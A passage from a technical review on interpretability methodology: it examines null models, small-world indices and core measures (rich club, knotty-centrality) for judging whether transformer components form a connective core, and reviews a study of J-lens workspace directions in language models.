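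Some of the variation comes from the method. When Wu and colleagues drew several sets of 1,000 examples from the same template, CEAP chose edges at least as consistently as EAP-IG, and often more consistently. Méloux and colleagues resampled the dataset 100 times for each of three models and also varied the prompt wording, how they corrupted the input, the estimator and the rule for combining scores. Nearly all of these changes gave very different sets of edges. In GPT-2 small, even the exact patching scores varied widely between examples of the same task, so better approximations can't remove all of the instability.

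More data reduces sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searched for important edges in image models 20 times per image class, using 8 to 128 images each time, and the overlap between runs rose steadily with the number of images. The edges that appeared in every run still differed between classes.

This is evidence against a single set of edges that a model uses for everything, but weaker evidence against a core. A hub could connect to different partners on each template and still keep a high degree, which an overlap score for edges would not reveal. A fairer test would repeat the analysis for nodes, using pairs of inputs that differ in more than one word so that fewer signals are the same in both.

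### When a recurring node is a hub

A feature's presence in most pruned graphs shows only that it is often active and often affects the next token. Calling it a hub also requires showing that it has more or stronger connections than features from the same layer that are active equally often and at similar positions in the text. The comparison should use graphs from before pruning, or apply the same pruning to the randomised graphs. It should also count incoming and outgoing connections separately, using the original signed weights.

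The prompts need to cover different tasks, wordings and output tokens, and preferably one set is used to choose the candidate hubs and another to measure them. Training a second transcoder, preferably of a different size, would show whether the hub belongs to the model or to one set of features. A matching result from edge patching between whole components would be even stronger evidence, because that graph includes the attention heads.

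The last requirement is an intervention that measures the effect on other nodes as well as on the output. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the changes in later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so influence is a reasonable guide to where to look for effects. But agreement for direct edges is almost automatic when the attention patterns stay frozen, because the test then uses the same linear routes that define the edge. The test is therefore informative mainly about whether the effect continues beyond the direct targets. Predictions from the corrected replacement model were fairly accurate one layer after a change but much less accurate over several layers, the distance over which a core would have to act.

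## Null models and small-world measures

Whether a node counts as a hub, or a graph as small-world, depends on the null model used for comparison. A good null model keeps everything that the architecture and the graph construction impose, and removes only the structure that training is supposed to have produced. Removing more than that makes side effects of the construction look like discoveries, while removing less hides the structure being tested.

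Researchers rarely adapt the null model to the data. Bialonski points out that the vast majority of network studies use the same random models, whether the edges represent power lines or statistical relations between brain signals.

### Randomising the edges

The simplest null model is a random graph with the same number of nodes and edges. It preserves no other structure, so almost any transformer graph will differ from it, if only because the transformer has layers.

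Degree-preserving edge swaps are stricter. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick two edges at random, *a–b* and *c–d*.
2. Replace them with *a–d* and *c–b*, so that each node keeps its number of edges.
3. Undo the swap if it joins a node to itself or duplicates an existing edge.
4. Repeat until further swaps no longer make the graph less like the original.

To decide when to stop swapping, one can track the share of node pairs whose connection status differs from the original graph. For a brain network in *Modeling communication processes in the human connectome through cooperative learning* (2018), this share levelled off after about 15,000 swaps. *White Matter Network Architecture Guides Direct Electrical Stimulation Through Optimal State Transitions* (2018) used 20,000 swaps per network. Larger graphs need more swaps. A graph of the 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B at 25% density has 56,364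 edges, and 20,000 swaps would leave about half of them in place.

Edge swaps keep each node's degree but not its strength, because the weights move with the edges. *Influence of Neighborhood SES on Functional Brain Network Development* (2018) therefore compared weighted brain networks with two null models, one that preserved degrees and one that also preserved strengths.

### Randomising a graph with layers

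Ordinary swaps ignore layers, so they create edges that a transformer cannot have. If a graph of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has edges only between different layers, about 7.7% of its edges will join heads in the same layer after enough swaps, because 792 of the 10,296 pairs of heads share a layer. If the graph has edges only between adjacent layers, about 85% of its edges will be impossible after swapping. This graph has a clustering coefficient of 0, while its swapped copies have about 0.15. The model would then seem to have unusually few triangles, although the layout of the graph rules them out.

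Swaps that keep the direction of each edge can still create edges that run backwards. Replacing *a → b* and *c → d* with *a → d* and *c → b* preserves every node's in-degree and out-degree, but *a* may come after *d*, or *c* after *b*. In a sparse graph with the degree pattern of the residual-path graph, about one edge in six would run backwards or sideways.

*Random acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) proposes a null model for networks whose nodes have a natural order, and gives feed-forward neural networks as one example. The model fixes the order of the nodes and the number of incoming and outgoing edges at each one. For a transformer, the algorithm would cut every edge in half, then go through the nodes from first to last and join each loose incoming end to a randomly chosen free outgoing end at an earlier node. All permitted ways of joining the ends are equally likely.

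Heads in the same layer have no order, so the algorithm needs a small change. *Breadth, Depth, and Flux of Course-Prerequisite Networks* (2025) groups university courses into ordered strata, where courses in the same stratum also have no order, and shuffles the courses within each stratum before applying the algorithm. For a transformer, this would still allow edges within a layer. Handling a whole layer at once, and joining its incoming ends only to free outgoing ends in earlier layers, avoids this and is a better solution.

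The order matters for anyone looking for a connective core, because a null model without it can create one. Suppose every permitted edge between GPT-2 small's heads is present with the same probability $p$, so there is no core. A head in layer 6 has $72p$ outgoing edges on average, a head in layer 7 has $72p$ incoming edges, and the whole graph has $9504p$ edges. An ordinary directed random graph with these degrees would have, for each such pair of heads, an expected number of edges of

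$$\frac{k^{\mathrm{out}}\,k^{\mathrm{in}}}{m} = \frac{72p\times 72p}{9504p} \approx 0.55\,p$$

The true value is $p$, so layers 6 and 7 appear to have 1.8 times as many edges between them as chance would give. The same calculation gives $1.83p$ for a head in layer 1 and one in layer 12, so the two ends of the model appear poorly connected. The middle of the model looks like a dense core only because the null model places some of its edges on impossible pairs. Karrer and Newman work out a continuous version of this degree pattern, and their model correctly gives every pair the same probability.

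*Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010) objects that real networks violate the assumptions of Karrer and Newman's model because they are finite and contain densely connected regions. For example, the algorithm can join the same two nodes more than once. Karrer and Newman show that such duplicates are negligible in large sparse networks, but if a quarter of the permitted pairs are connected, roughly 12% of the edges would be duplicates. At such densities, it is safer to use directed swaps and reject any that create a duplicate or an edge that doesn't lead to a later layer.

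One can use these null models to test whether high-degree heads connect to each other unusually often. Testing for hubs requires a null model in which degrees vary. Shuffling the edge weights within each pair of layers before applying the threshold provides one, since it preserves the number of edges between each pair of layers but lets the number at each head change.

### Randomising the weights

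A natural null model for a weight graph randomises the weights themselves. Shuffling the entries within each weight matrix keeps the layer sizes and the distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used this control in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They measured how well a network's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Trained networks were usually more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, and often more clusterable than networks with the same distribution of weights. The second comparison is more informative because training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement. Some of the apparent modularity disappeared under this stricter control.

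Shuffling a whole matrix also removes differences in scale between neurons, so it can't rule out that hubs come from scale alone. Testing for that requires a null model that preserves scale. For a graph of virtual weights between neurons, one can build such a model by giving every reading and writing vector a random direction while keeping its length.

For attention heads, the null model should also preserve the spectrum of each matrix. The spectrum is the set of singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are random rotations, then

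$$W \;\to\; R_1 W R_2$$

keeps the singular values and randomises the directions. The rotations must be drawn separately for each head, since rotating the whole residual stream at once would not change any composition score.

The spectrum matters because composition scores vary more between heads dominated by a few directions. If two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small each use 64 directions equally, their score is close to 0.036, and fewer than 1% of such pairs score above 0.037. If each head uses a single direction, the score is the absolute cosine between two random directions, and about 30% of pairs score above 0.037. Shuffling a matrix's entries spreads its weight over many directions, so scores between shuffled copies vary too little. Many unrelated pairs of heads dominated by a few directions would then look significantly connected.

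Rotation can also test the hubs that Zheng and colleagues found among residual stream entries. One can record the stream on the same texts, multiply every vector by the same random rotation and rebuild the correlation graph. This keeps the overall pattern of variation but destroys its alignment with the original axes. If the rotated graphs have equally large hubs, the original hubs are not evidence that those particular entries are special.

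### Untrained models

An untrained model with the same architecture is the most complete control for effects of the architecture. The researcher runs it on the same text, applies the same measure and threshold, and compares the results with those from the trained model. These results already include the effects of the causal mask and the shared residual stream, and any effects of the text.

Research on sparse autoencoders shows why this control is necessary. A sparse autoencoder learns to represent a model's activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, much as in circuit tracing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters. They used an automated method to describe the features and score the descriptions, and the features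 scored about as well as those from trained transformers.

The residual stream of a transformer with random weights still contains information about the current token, so a feature can respond to particular words even though the model has learned nothing about them. Interpretable nodes are therefore not enough to show that a graph describes learned computation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this warning to several interpretability methods, including probes and even some causal analyses, which it argues can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people, and found apparent brain activity when they used inadequate statistics. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that has uncertainty and should be tested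 against alternatives.

If a trained model scores higher than an untrained one on a measure, that shows only that training changed the measure. The change could come from larger weights, attention sinks or a few entries with extreme values. An untrained model is therefore best combined with null models that keep some of what training changed, such as the scale of each neuron. Attribution graphs pose a further problem, because an untrained model has no sensible next token to explain. One can still trace its most likely output, but the graph might differ from a trained model's simply because that output is arbitrary.

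Several untrained models are better than one, since each is a single random draw. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of random copies. If a trained model scores higher than all 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 1,000 copies it can be as low as about 0.001. Testing each of 144 heads at the 1% level would produce about 1.4 false hubs on average. Comparing the highest degree in the real graph with the highest degree in each randomised copy can avoid this.

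### Randomising activations

For an activation-correlation graph, the simplest null model is to shuffle each unit's activity across tokens independently and rebuild the graph. This preserves the number of samples and each unit's distribution, so the rebuilt graph can still contain triangles formed by chance correlations. However, it destroys every relation between units, including those that come only from the text.

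Hlinka and colleagues explain that this test is weak because a null model of independent processes is false whenever the units are related in any way. Rejecting it is equally compatible with a small-world network and with random wiring, so it can't support a claim about the graph's shape.

A better shuffle preserves the relations between units that can arise without communication. For instance, one can take each unit's activity from a different text while keeping the token positions aligned, which preserves drift over the course of a text and spikes at the first token. Hubs that result from these effects would then also appear in the shuffled graphs.

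The graph of head similarities that Huang and colleagues built needs a different shuffle, because heads with more directions had higher similarity scores even in unrelated data. Reordering the questions separately for each head and then recomputing all the similarities would keep each head's number of directions while removing any real relation between heads.

#### Random correlation matrices

Another approach is to generate a random but valid correlation matrix and apply the usual threshold to it. Masuda and colleagues note in their review that a symmetric matrix of independent random numbers between −1 and 1 is almost never valid unless it is small, because correlations constrain each other.

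MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, show that standard community detection assumes a null model that correlations cannot satisfy, which biases the communities it finds. They use random matrix theory instead. If $N$ independent series each have $T$ samples, with $T > N$ and both numbers large, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix lie between

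$$\lambda_\pm = \left(1\pm\sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

An eigenvalue measures how much variation follows one shared pattern, in units of a single series' variance. For the 768 entries of GPT-2 small's residual stream over 1,024 independent tokens, noise alone would produce eigenvalues between about 0.02 and 3.48. A shared pattern could therefore account for more than three entries' worth of variance and still be noise. The upper limit should be higher for real text, because successive tokens are not independent.

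MacMahon and Garlaschelli treat the part of the matrix with eigenvalues up to $\lambda_+$ as random. They can also remove the component with the largest eigenvalue, which in stock prices represents the movement of the whole market. In a transformer, the corresponding component might reflect position in the text or the influence of a core on the rest of the network, so removing it automatically could destroy evidence of a core. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) applied the method to dengue fever data and skipped this step because it found no clear equivalent of the market pattern.

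Neither version generates random samples, but a model that Masuda, Kojaku and Sano (2018) developed as a counterpart to edge swaps, in *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength*, does. The model finds the most random Gaussian distribution that keeps each unit's variance and its expected total correlation with the others. It then draws as many samples as the original data had and computes their correlations, so the result is always a valid correlation matrix.

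They tested clustering in five datasets: a questionnaire, two brain scans and two sets of stock prices, using 1,000 random matrices for each comparison. By a standard weighted measure, clustering in all five was significantly higher than in white noise but significantly lower than in the strength-preserving model. A second measure, designed to discount indirect relations, was higher than in the strength-preserving model for all five, although not significantly so for the Japanese stocks. The same data can therefore seem to have too many triangles or too few, depending on the null model and the measure.

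The strength-preserving model's fitting procedure often fails when there are fewer samples than units, so the model can't be used for most graphs of residual-stream entries built from a single text. It would suit a graph of a few hundred heads measured over thousands of tokens.

### Three null models on one dataset

Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, made the most direct comparison of edge swaps with alternatives for correlation data. They measured grey matter volume in 90 brain regions in 31 healthy young people and 28 survivors of childhood leukaemia. For each group, they correlated the volumes of each pair of regions across people and kept between 22% and 50% of the possible edges.

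They compared these graphs with three null models. The first used edge swaps. The second, the Hirschberger-Qi-Steuer (HQS) method, generated random covariance matrices whose entries had a similar distribution to the real ones. The third shuffled each person's volumes and recomputed the correlations.

Edge swaps gave the highest clustering ratio because they destroy the triangles that correlation imposes. HQS null networks keep such triangles, and the small-world index measured against them was below 1.2. The index was above 1 with all three null models, so the brain data still counted as small-world, but its size depended on which model was used.

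The comparison between the two groups was less stable. The table gives p-values for the difference between healthy people and survivors.

| Difference between groups | Edge swaps | HQS | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering ratio, all densities | 0.046 | 0.151 | 0.371 |
| Small-world index, all densities | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.247 |
| Small-world index, densities of 22–30% | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.127 |

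At the usual significance level of 0.05, clustering differed with edge swaps but not with the other two methods. The raw clustering coefficients did not differ significantly (p = 0.164). At low densities, the difference in the small-world index was significant only with HQS. At higher densities, even the direction of the difference in path length depended on the null model.

Hosseini and Kesler conclude that there is no gold-standard null model. HQS is better for clustering but doesn't preserve degrees, which makes it less suitable for path length. Shuffling the data changed the distribution of correlations, which also affects clustering.

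These results bear directly on the small-world index of language models. Huang and colleagues cite Hosseini and Kesler as their source for edge swaps, but Hosseini and Kesler argue that edge swaps lead to overestimates of small-world structure in correlation graphs. The similarity measured in the brain study is not identical to the similarity between attention heads, so one can't simply apply the study's correction to attention heads. Until someone repeats the analysis with reordered questions, it is unclear how much of the index reflects the way the graph was built.

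### Comparing small-world measures

Even with a suitable null model, the choice of small-world measure matters. The older index, $\sigma$, uses path length $L$:

$$\sigma = \frac{C/C_{\mathrm{rand}}}{L/L_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

Because a random graph has almost no clustering when it is sparse, $\sigma$ can be large even if the real graph has little clustering in absolute terms. Two alternatives also compare the graph with a lattice, in which nodes connect only to their nearest neighbours. The first is

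$$\omega = \frac{L_{\mathrm{rand}}}{L}-\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{latt}}}$$

According to *Analyzing complex functional brain networks*, $\omega$ is close to 0 for small-world graphs, positive for more random ones and negative for more lattice-like ones. The second is the small-world propensity of Muldoon and colleagues:

$$\phi = 1-\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_C^2+\Delta_L^2}{2}},\qquad \Delta_C=\frac{C_{\mathrm{latt}}-C}{C_{\mathrm{latt}}-C_{\mathrm{rand}}},\qquad \Delta_L=\frac{L-L_{\mathrm{rand}}}{L_{\mathrm{latt}}-L_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

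Here $\Delta_C$ measures how far clustering falls short of the lattice's, and $\Delta_L$ measures how far path length exceeds the random graph's. Muldoon and colleagues use 0.6 as a reference value for strong small-world structure, which they describe as a pragmatic choice.

The next table shows the three measures for graphs with 100 nodes and an average degree of 10. The first two rows are the reference graphs, and the other two are invented examples.

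| Graph | Clustering | Path length | $\sigma$ | $\omega$ | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice | 0.67 | 5.45 | 2.8 | −0.59 | 0.29 |
| Random graph | 0.10 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Strong clustering, short paths | 0.49 | 2.65 | 4.2 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Weak clustering, short paths | 0.20 | 2.30 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Both invented graphs count as small-world under the common rule that $\sigma > 1$, but so does the ring lattice, which lacks the short paths of a small-world graph. The other two measures identify only the graph with strong clustering as small-world. A random graph already has a $\phi$ of 0.29, so a value like 0.4 is weak evidence of small-world structure.

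#### Size and density

The index $\sigma$ also depends on the number of nodes. In a lattice-like graph with a fixed average degree, clustering doesn't change as the graph grows, but $C_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is roughly the average degree divided by the number of nodes. For example, a small-world graph made by rewiring 10% of the edges of a ring lattice with an average degree of 10 has a clustering of about 0.49. That is 4.8 times the random value for 100 nodes and 49 times for 1,000 nodes, although both graphs are built the same way.

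van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, showed this effect in simulations and illustrated the problem with a map of human brain connections. Divided into 998 regions, the brain had a $\sigma$ of 7.84. When they merged the regions into 66 larger ones, $\sigma$ fell to 1.84. In their simulations, random graphs with matching degrees did little to solve the problem.

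The clustering ratio depends less on the number of nodes when density is fixed. If the average degree rises from 10 to 100 as the number of nodes rises from 100 to 1,000, the ratio in the rewired lattice changes only from 4.8 to 5.4. Huang and colleagues used the same density for all their models, so this effect is unlikely to explain most of the differences they found between models with 512 and 1,600 heads. It might explain most of the differences between studies, though, because those vary in both density and number of nodes.

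Density limits the index because clustering can't exceed 1 and $C_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is about equal to the density. The clustering ratio can therefore reach about 100 at a density of 1% but only about 4 at 25%. Small-world propensity reduces this dependence by dividing by the range between lattice and random values. Van Wijk and colleagues tested a similar correction on its own and found that it helped, although path length still depended on the number of nodes. They found no method that made comparisons fully unbiased.

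#### The worm's nervous system

The nervous system of *C. elegans* is the classic small-world network in biology, with a $\sigma$ of about 4.7. Muldoon and colleagues calculated $\phi$ for a map of 279 of its neurons and got just below 0.6, the lowest of the five brain networks they studied. The network's paths were nearly as short as a random graph's, but its clustering was far below a lattice's. If its paths had been exactly as short as a random graph's, a $\phi$ of 0.6 would mean that its clustering was only 43% of the way from random to lattice.

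The worm's clustering is therefore several times higher than chance, but still much closer to random than people usually assume. Muldoon and colleagues recommend using $\phi$ to compare degrees of small-world structure instead of sorting networks into two classes. Bassett and Bullmore raise the related concern that we might learn little about a system by calling it small-world, because so many systems qualify. They also discuss more sensitive studies of monkey brains, which found so many connections that other researchers questioned whether the concept was still relevant. The same question applies even more strongly to a transformer's weight graph, in which every permitted connection is present.

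#### What the measures assume about communication

Both $\omega$ and $\phi$ need a lattice for comparison, and it isn't obvious how to build one from attention heads. A ring has no first or last layer, and it would connect heads that can't communicate. A more suitable reference might connect each head only to heads in the nearest later layers, but no one has established a standard version.

*An integrative dynamical perspective for graph theory* (Zamora-López and Gilson, 2023) shows that common graph measures rest on the implicit assumption that each node sends a copy of everything it receives to all its neighbours at every step. If $A$ is the matrix of edges, the entry $(A^3)_{ii}$ counts the copies that return to node $i$ after three steps, and the clustering coefficient depends on this number.

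Within one pass through a transformer, nothing returns to an earlier layer, so every $(A^3)_{ii}$ is zero. Clustering can be positive only if the analyst ignores edge direction or counts one-way triangles, in which one head influences another both directly and through a third. Components also add their outputs to a shared stream rather than sending separate copies along each edge. Zamora-López and Gilson suggest choosing a model that fits how signals spread in the system and deriving the measures from it. A directed measure of how much influence passes through each component would match a claim about a connective core more closely than any small-world index.

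### Matching the null model to the graph

For each graph, the table lists the main structure that can appear without any relevant learning, and the least demanding null model that accounts for it. Each randomised graph must go through the same thresholding and pruning as the original.

| Graph | Structure that can appear without learning | Least null model that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight graph with every edge kept | Central middle layers, or high clustering, depending on the layout | Random weights in the same layout |
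| Thresholded graph of virtual weights between neurons | Hubs and a dense core among neurons with larger weights | Random directions for each neuron's vectors, with their lengths kept |
| Composition scores between heads | Strong edges between unrelated heads that use few directions | Separate random rotations of each head's matrices, with the singular values kept |
| Correlations between units | Triangles, which raise the small-world index | Random correlation matrices that preserve each unit's strength |
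| Correlations driven by position or first-token spikes | Hubs that appear in every text | Each unit's activity taken from a different text, with positions aligned |
| Canonical correlations between heads | A dense core of heads with many directions | Questions reordered separately for each head |
| Attention graph | Hubs among early tokens, caused by the causal mask | Attention weights shuffled among the positions each token can attend to |
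| Patching scores between components | A central group in the middle layers | For a core, a random acyclic graph with no edges within layers; for a hub, scores shuffled within each pair of layers |
| Attribution graph of features | High influence in early layers and among features that are nearly always active | Each node's incoming weights shuffled among sources in the same layer that are active about equally often |

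## Testing a claim that a transformer has a connective core

A set of nodes can stand out against a good null model and still not be a connective core. The claim that it is one has at least five parts, and a set can pass some of them and fail others:

- **Dense links.** Members influence each other more strongly than chance would give for nodes in their layers.
- **Centrality.** Much of the influence that other parts of the model have on each other passes through the set.
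- **Wide reading and writing.** The set takes input from many parts, and many parts use its output.
- **General use.** The same members do this on many different tasks.
- **Causal need.** Disabling the set disrupts the rest of the model more than disabling a comparable set.

For example, the hub entries that Zheng and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 pass a version of the last part of the test but can't pass the first part, because they all lie in one layer.

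### Two scores for a candidate core

The rich-club coefficient measures dense links among high-degree nodes. If $N_k$ nodes have a degree above $k$ and $E_k$ edges run among them, then in an undirected graph

$$\phi(k)=\frac{2E_k}{N_k(N_k-1)},\qquad \rho(k)=\frac{\phi(k)}{\phi_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)}$$

where $\phi_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is the average over random graphs with the same degrees. The division is necessary because nodes with many edges will often link to each other by chance. A network has a rich club if $\rho$ is well above 1 at high $k$.

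Shanahan and Wildie give an example of a core that this misses. In a network of several modules, one module links to all the others, and the others have no links among themselves. Every route between two outer modules runs through the central one, but its nodes have ordinary degrees. Knotty-centrality can find such a core because it combines density with betweenness. For a set $S$ of $N_S$ nodes (at least two) with $E_S$ directed edges among them,

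$$KC(S)=\frac{E_S}{N_S(N_S-1)}\;\sum_{i\in S}\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

The first factor is the density inside the set, and the second is the set's share of all the betweenness in the graph. An undirected edge counts as two directed ones. The score is 1 if every member links to every other and nodes outside the set have no betweenness. A compact version multiplies the score by the share of nodes outside the set, $1-N_S/N$, to favour small sets.

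In the five-node example from the first section, node 3 has all the betweenness, so the four pairs that include it and the two triangles all tie with a score of 1. The compact score is higher for the pairs (0.6) than for the triangles (0.4), but the four pairs still tie. A node with no betweenness can therefore enter the "core" just by having an edge to a central node. The rich-club coefficient can't be computed above $k=2$, since only node 3 has a higher degree.

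Finding the best set is hard because a graph of 144 heads has about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. Shanahan and Wildie rank the nodes by betweenness, try every subset of the top ten, and then add more nodes as long as the score rises. An improved version repeats the exhaustive step with the next ten nodes and also favours nodes whose neighbours have high betweenness. Neither version is certain to find the best set. To judge the result, Shanahan and Wildie divide its score by the average best score in random graphs with the same degrees, which gives the knotty-centre index.

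The two scores can pick out different nodes. In the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes, the rich club has 26 members and the knotty centre has four, with no overlap. Those four nodes have between four and seven edges each, while the best-connected node in the grid has 19. They have about 4.7% of the grid's betweenness and four of the six possible links among them, so their knotty-centrality is only about 0.03, though a score that low can still stand out in a large, sparse network.

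The scores agree better in brains, at least in the cat's. The knotty centre of the cat's cortex contains 13 of 52 regions, including all 11 with unusually high degree, which earlier work had identified as a rich club, and all eight with unusually high betweenness. The compact version keeps nine of the 13.

The human result depends much more on which version of the knotty centre is used. For the 66 regions mapped by Hagmann and colleagues, the ordinary knotty centre contains more than 40% of the network. It includes the whole "structural core" that Hagmann's team had reported, but a set that large is not very selective. The compact version has 11 regions, including only six from the structural core and omitting the other eight. Shanahan and Wildie say it is unclear which version is more informative.

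### What the scores return before any training

One can calculate what both scores would be without any learning by using a transformer in which every permitted edge is present. The values here are for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and the search considers sets of consecutive whole layers.

| Score | Layered graph | Residual-path graph |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised rich club | 0.99, for the 120 heads outside the first and last layers | 1, for all 144 heads together |
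| Knotty centre, with direction | Layers 4 to 9, scoring 0.105 | Undefined |
| Compact knotty centre, with direction | Layers 5 to 7 or 6 to 8, scoring 0.069 | Undefined |

The rich-club coefficient correctly detects no core in either graph. Knotty-centrality finds a core of 72 heads in the layered graph, and adding or removing any one head lowers the score. This core appears because of the betweenness that middle layers get from depth alone.

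The knotty-centre index partly reveals this problem, which an analyst who reported only the members of the knotty centre would miss. In a random directed graph with the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, the heads in the first and last layers still have no betweenness, and the other 120 together score about 0.092. The index is therefore at most 1.15. A null model that also keeps the layers can only reproduce the original graph, so the index is exactly 1.

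In the residual-path graph, every node has a directed betweenness of 0, so the second factor is 0 divided by 0 and the score is undefined. Ignoring direction makes the score defined but not useful, because all heads then have equal betweenness. The knotty centre is the whole model, with a score of 0.92, and in the compact version any choice of six heads from each layer has the same top score.

The directed score is defined again after thresholding the residual-path graph, because two heads without a direct edge may now be connected only through other heads. But heads in the middle layers lie between the most pairs, so deleting edges at random would make the core reappear in those layers.

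### Density or routes

Some definitions of a core, including the rich club and the $k$-core, are based on density, so they depend on which nodes have edges to each other. The $k$-core is the set of nodes that remains after repeatedly deleting every node with fewer than $k$ edges. Other definitions are based on paths and pick out the nodes that lie between other nodes. Testing Shanahan's hypothesis requires both kinds, because a dense cluster isn't a connective core if paths between other nodes don't pass through it, and neither is a set of bottlenecks with few edges to each other.

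In a transformer, density should be calculated only over pairs of heads in different layers, because heads in the same layer can't influence each other within a forward pass. For twelve heads spread evenly over three layers, this leaves 48 of the 66 pairs. A set of heads within one layer has no such pairs, so it can't meet the claim's density requirement.

Path-based definitions have a more serious problem. Betweenness counts only shortest paths, and in the residual-path graph the shortest path from one component to another is always the direct edge. Even if one component's direct effect on another is tiny and nearly all its influence goes through a third, that route adds nothing to the third component's betweenness.

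Measuring the influence itself avoids this. Suppose component $a$ comes before the candidate set $S$ and component $b$ comes after it. Replace the output of $a$ with its output on another text, and let $T(a\to b)$ be the size of the change in the output of $b$. Then repeat the replacement while holding the outputs of $S$ at their original values, and call the result $T_S(a\to b)$. The share of the influence that depends on $S$ is

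$$M_S(a\to b)=1-\frac{T_S(a\to b)}{T(a\to b)}$$

If the change in $b$ is 2.0 normally and 0.5 with $S$ held fixed, the share carried by $S$ is 75%. The share can be negative when the route through $S$ partly cancels the direct one, so a study should report both changes as well as the share. Any large set in the middle of a model will carry some influence, so $S$ should be compared with other sets of the same size from the same layers.

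### A test without a thresholded graph

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of a workspace in a language model, though it does not use a graph. It studies directions in the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measures how they line up with the weights that read from the stream and write to it.

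They find the directions with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it estimates how a small change to the stream $h$ at position $t$ would alter the final stream at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final stream into a score for each item in the vocabulary. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction for one item, called its J-lens vector. Moving the stream along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later.

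These directions also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. When the team replaced the stream's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the model answered 6, although neither word was in the prompt.

The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It behaves like a workspace only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

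Working with directions avoids two problems that affected earlier graphs. The main tests use no edge cut-off, and rotating the whole residual stream would not change the alignment between the directions and the weights, because both would rotate together.

#### Do MLPs respond more strongly to these directions?

Gurnee and colleagues fed each J-lens vector into the next MLP layer on its own and measured the size of the output. They defined gain as this size divided by the median for random directions, so a typical random direction has a gain of 1. In the workspace layers, the gain of J-lens vectors rose to about 10, while the gain stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write to.

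The team calls this measure approximate, because an MLP's response to a direction depends on what else is in the stream. The measure may also be circular, because J-lens vectors are calculated from what affects the output and so tend to point towards directions that later layers amplify. Suppose the next MLP multiplies 10 out of 1,000 directions by 9, zeroes the rest and adds the result to the stream, which later layers leave unchanged. The J-lens vectors would then have a gain of about 7 even if the vocabulary's directions at the output were random.

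This can't be the whole explanation, since the same calculation gives gains near 1 in the early layers. A useful control would be to pass random output directions back through the same $J_\ell$ and measure their gain. If that gain were also about 10, the original result would be little evidence of anything specific to words or reports.

#### How many neurons read and write them?

A few neurons with very large responses could produce a high gain, so the breadth test counts neurons instead. The team ranked features from a sparse autoencoder by how sharply each one's direction picks out a few vocabulary items through the lens. They drew 2,000 features from each of six bands of this ranking, from the top 1% to the bottom half. For every MLP neuron, they then found the feature direction closest to its input weights.

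By chance, each band would get a sixth of the neurons. In the early workspace layers, the top band got up to 42% and the bottom band 6%, with the others in order between them. A second version compared J-lens vectors with an equal number of neuron directions from adjacent layers, so by chance the J-lens vectors would be the best match for 50% of neurons. They were the best match for about 15% before the workspace layers and 60–65% within them.

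Many neurons therefore point towards this class of directions. But the count covers a whole band, so it doesn't show that any single direction reaches many neurons. Choosing one best match per neuron can also make some directions come up for many neurons without learning, just as some points appear in many nearest-neighbour lists. Rotating all the features together and repeating the count would measure how much of the preference comes from the features' geometry.

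The same test on output weights gave the same order of bands, but the preference peaked in the late workspace layers. Reading is thus most common early and writing most common late. A core that gathers information and then broadcasts it would seem to need the opposite order within a pass, since early layers can't read what later ones write. The peaks don't rule out such a core, because both kinds of connection occur throughout the band, but they make it harder to describe the band as a single hub.

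#### Which heads carry them between positions?

Gurnee and colleagues scored each attention head by how strongly its value and output weights transmit a group of directions, and by whether each direction remains recognisable in the output. A head that copies everything equally well gets no credit on the second measure. They ranked the heads on both measures, took the worse of each head's two ranks, and called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers the "broadcast heads" for that group.

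The controls here are stronger than for the MLPs. The team selected a separate 1% of heads for each of six groups of directions, including a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. Rotation keeps the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, but removes their alignment with the model's weights. The heads selected for the real J-lens vectors scored higher on both measures than those selected for any other group, so the geometry of the vectors doesn't explain the result.

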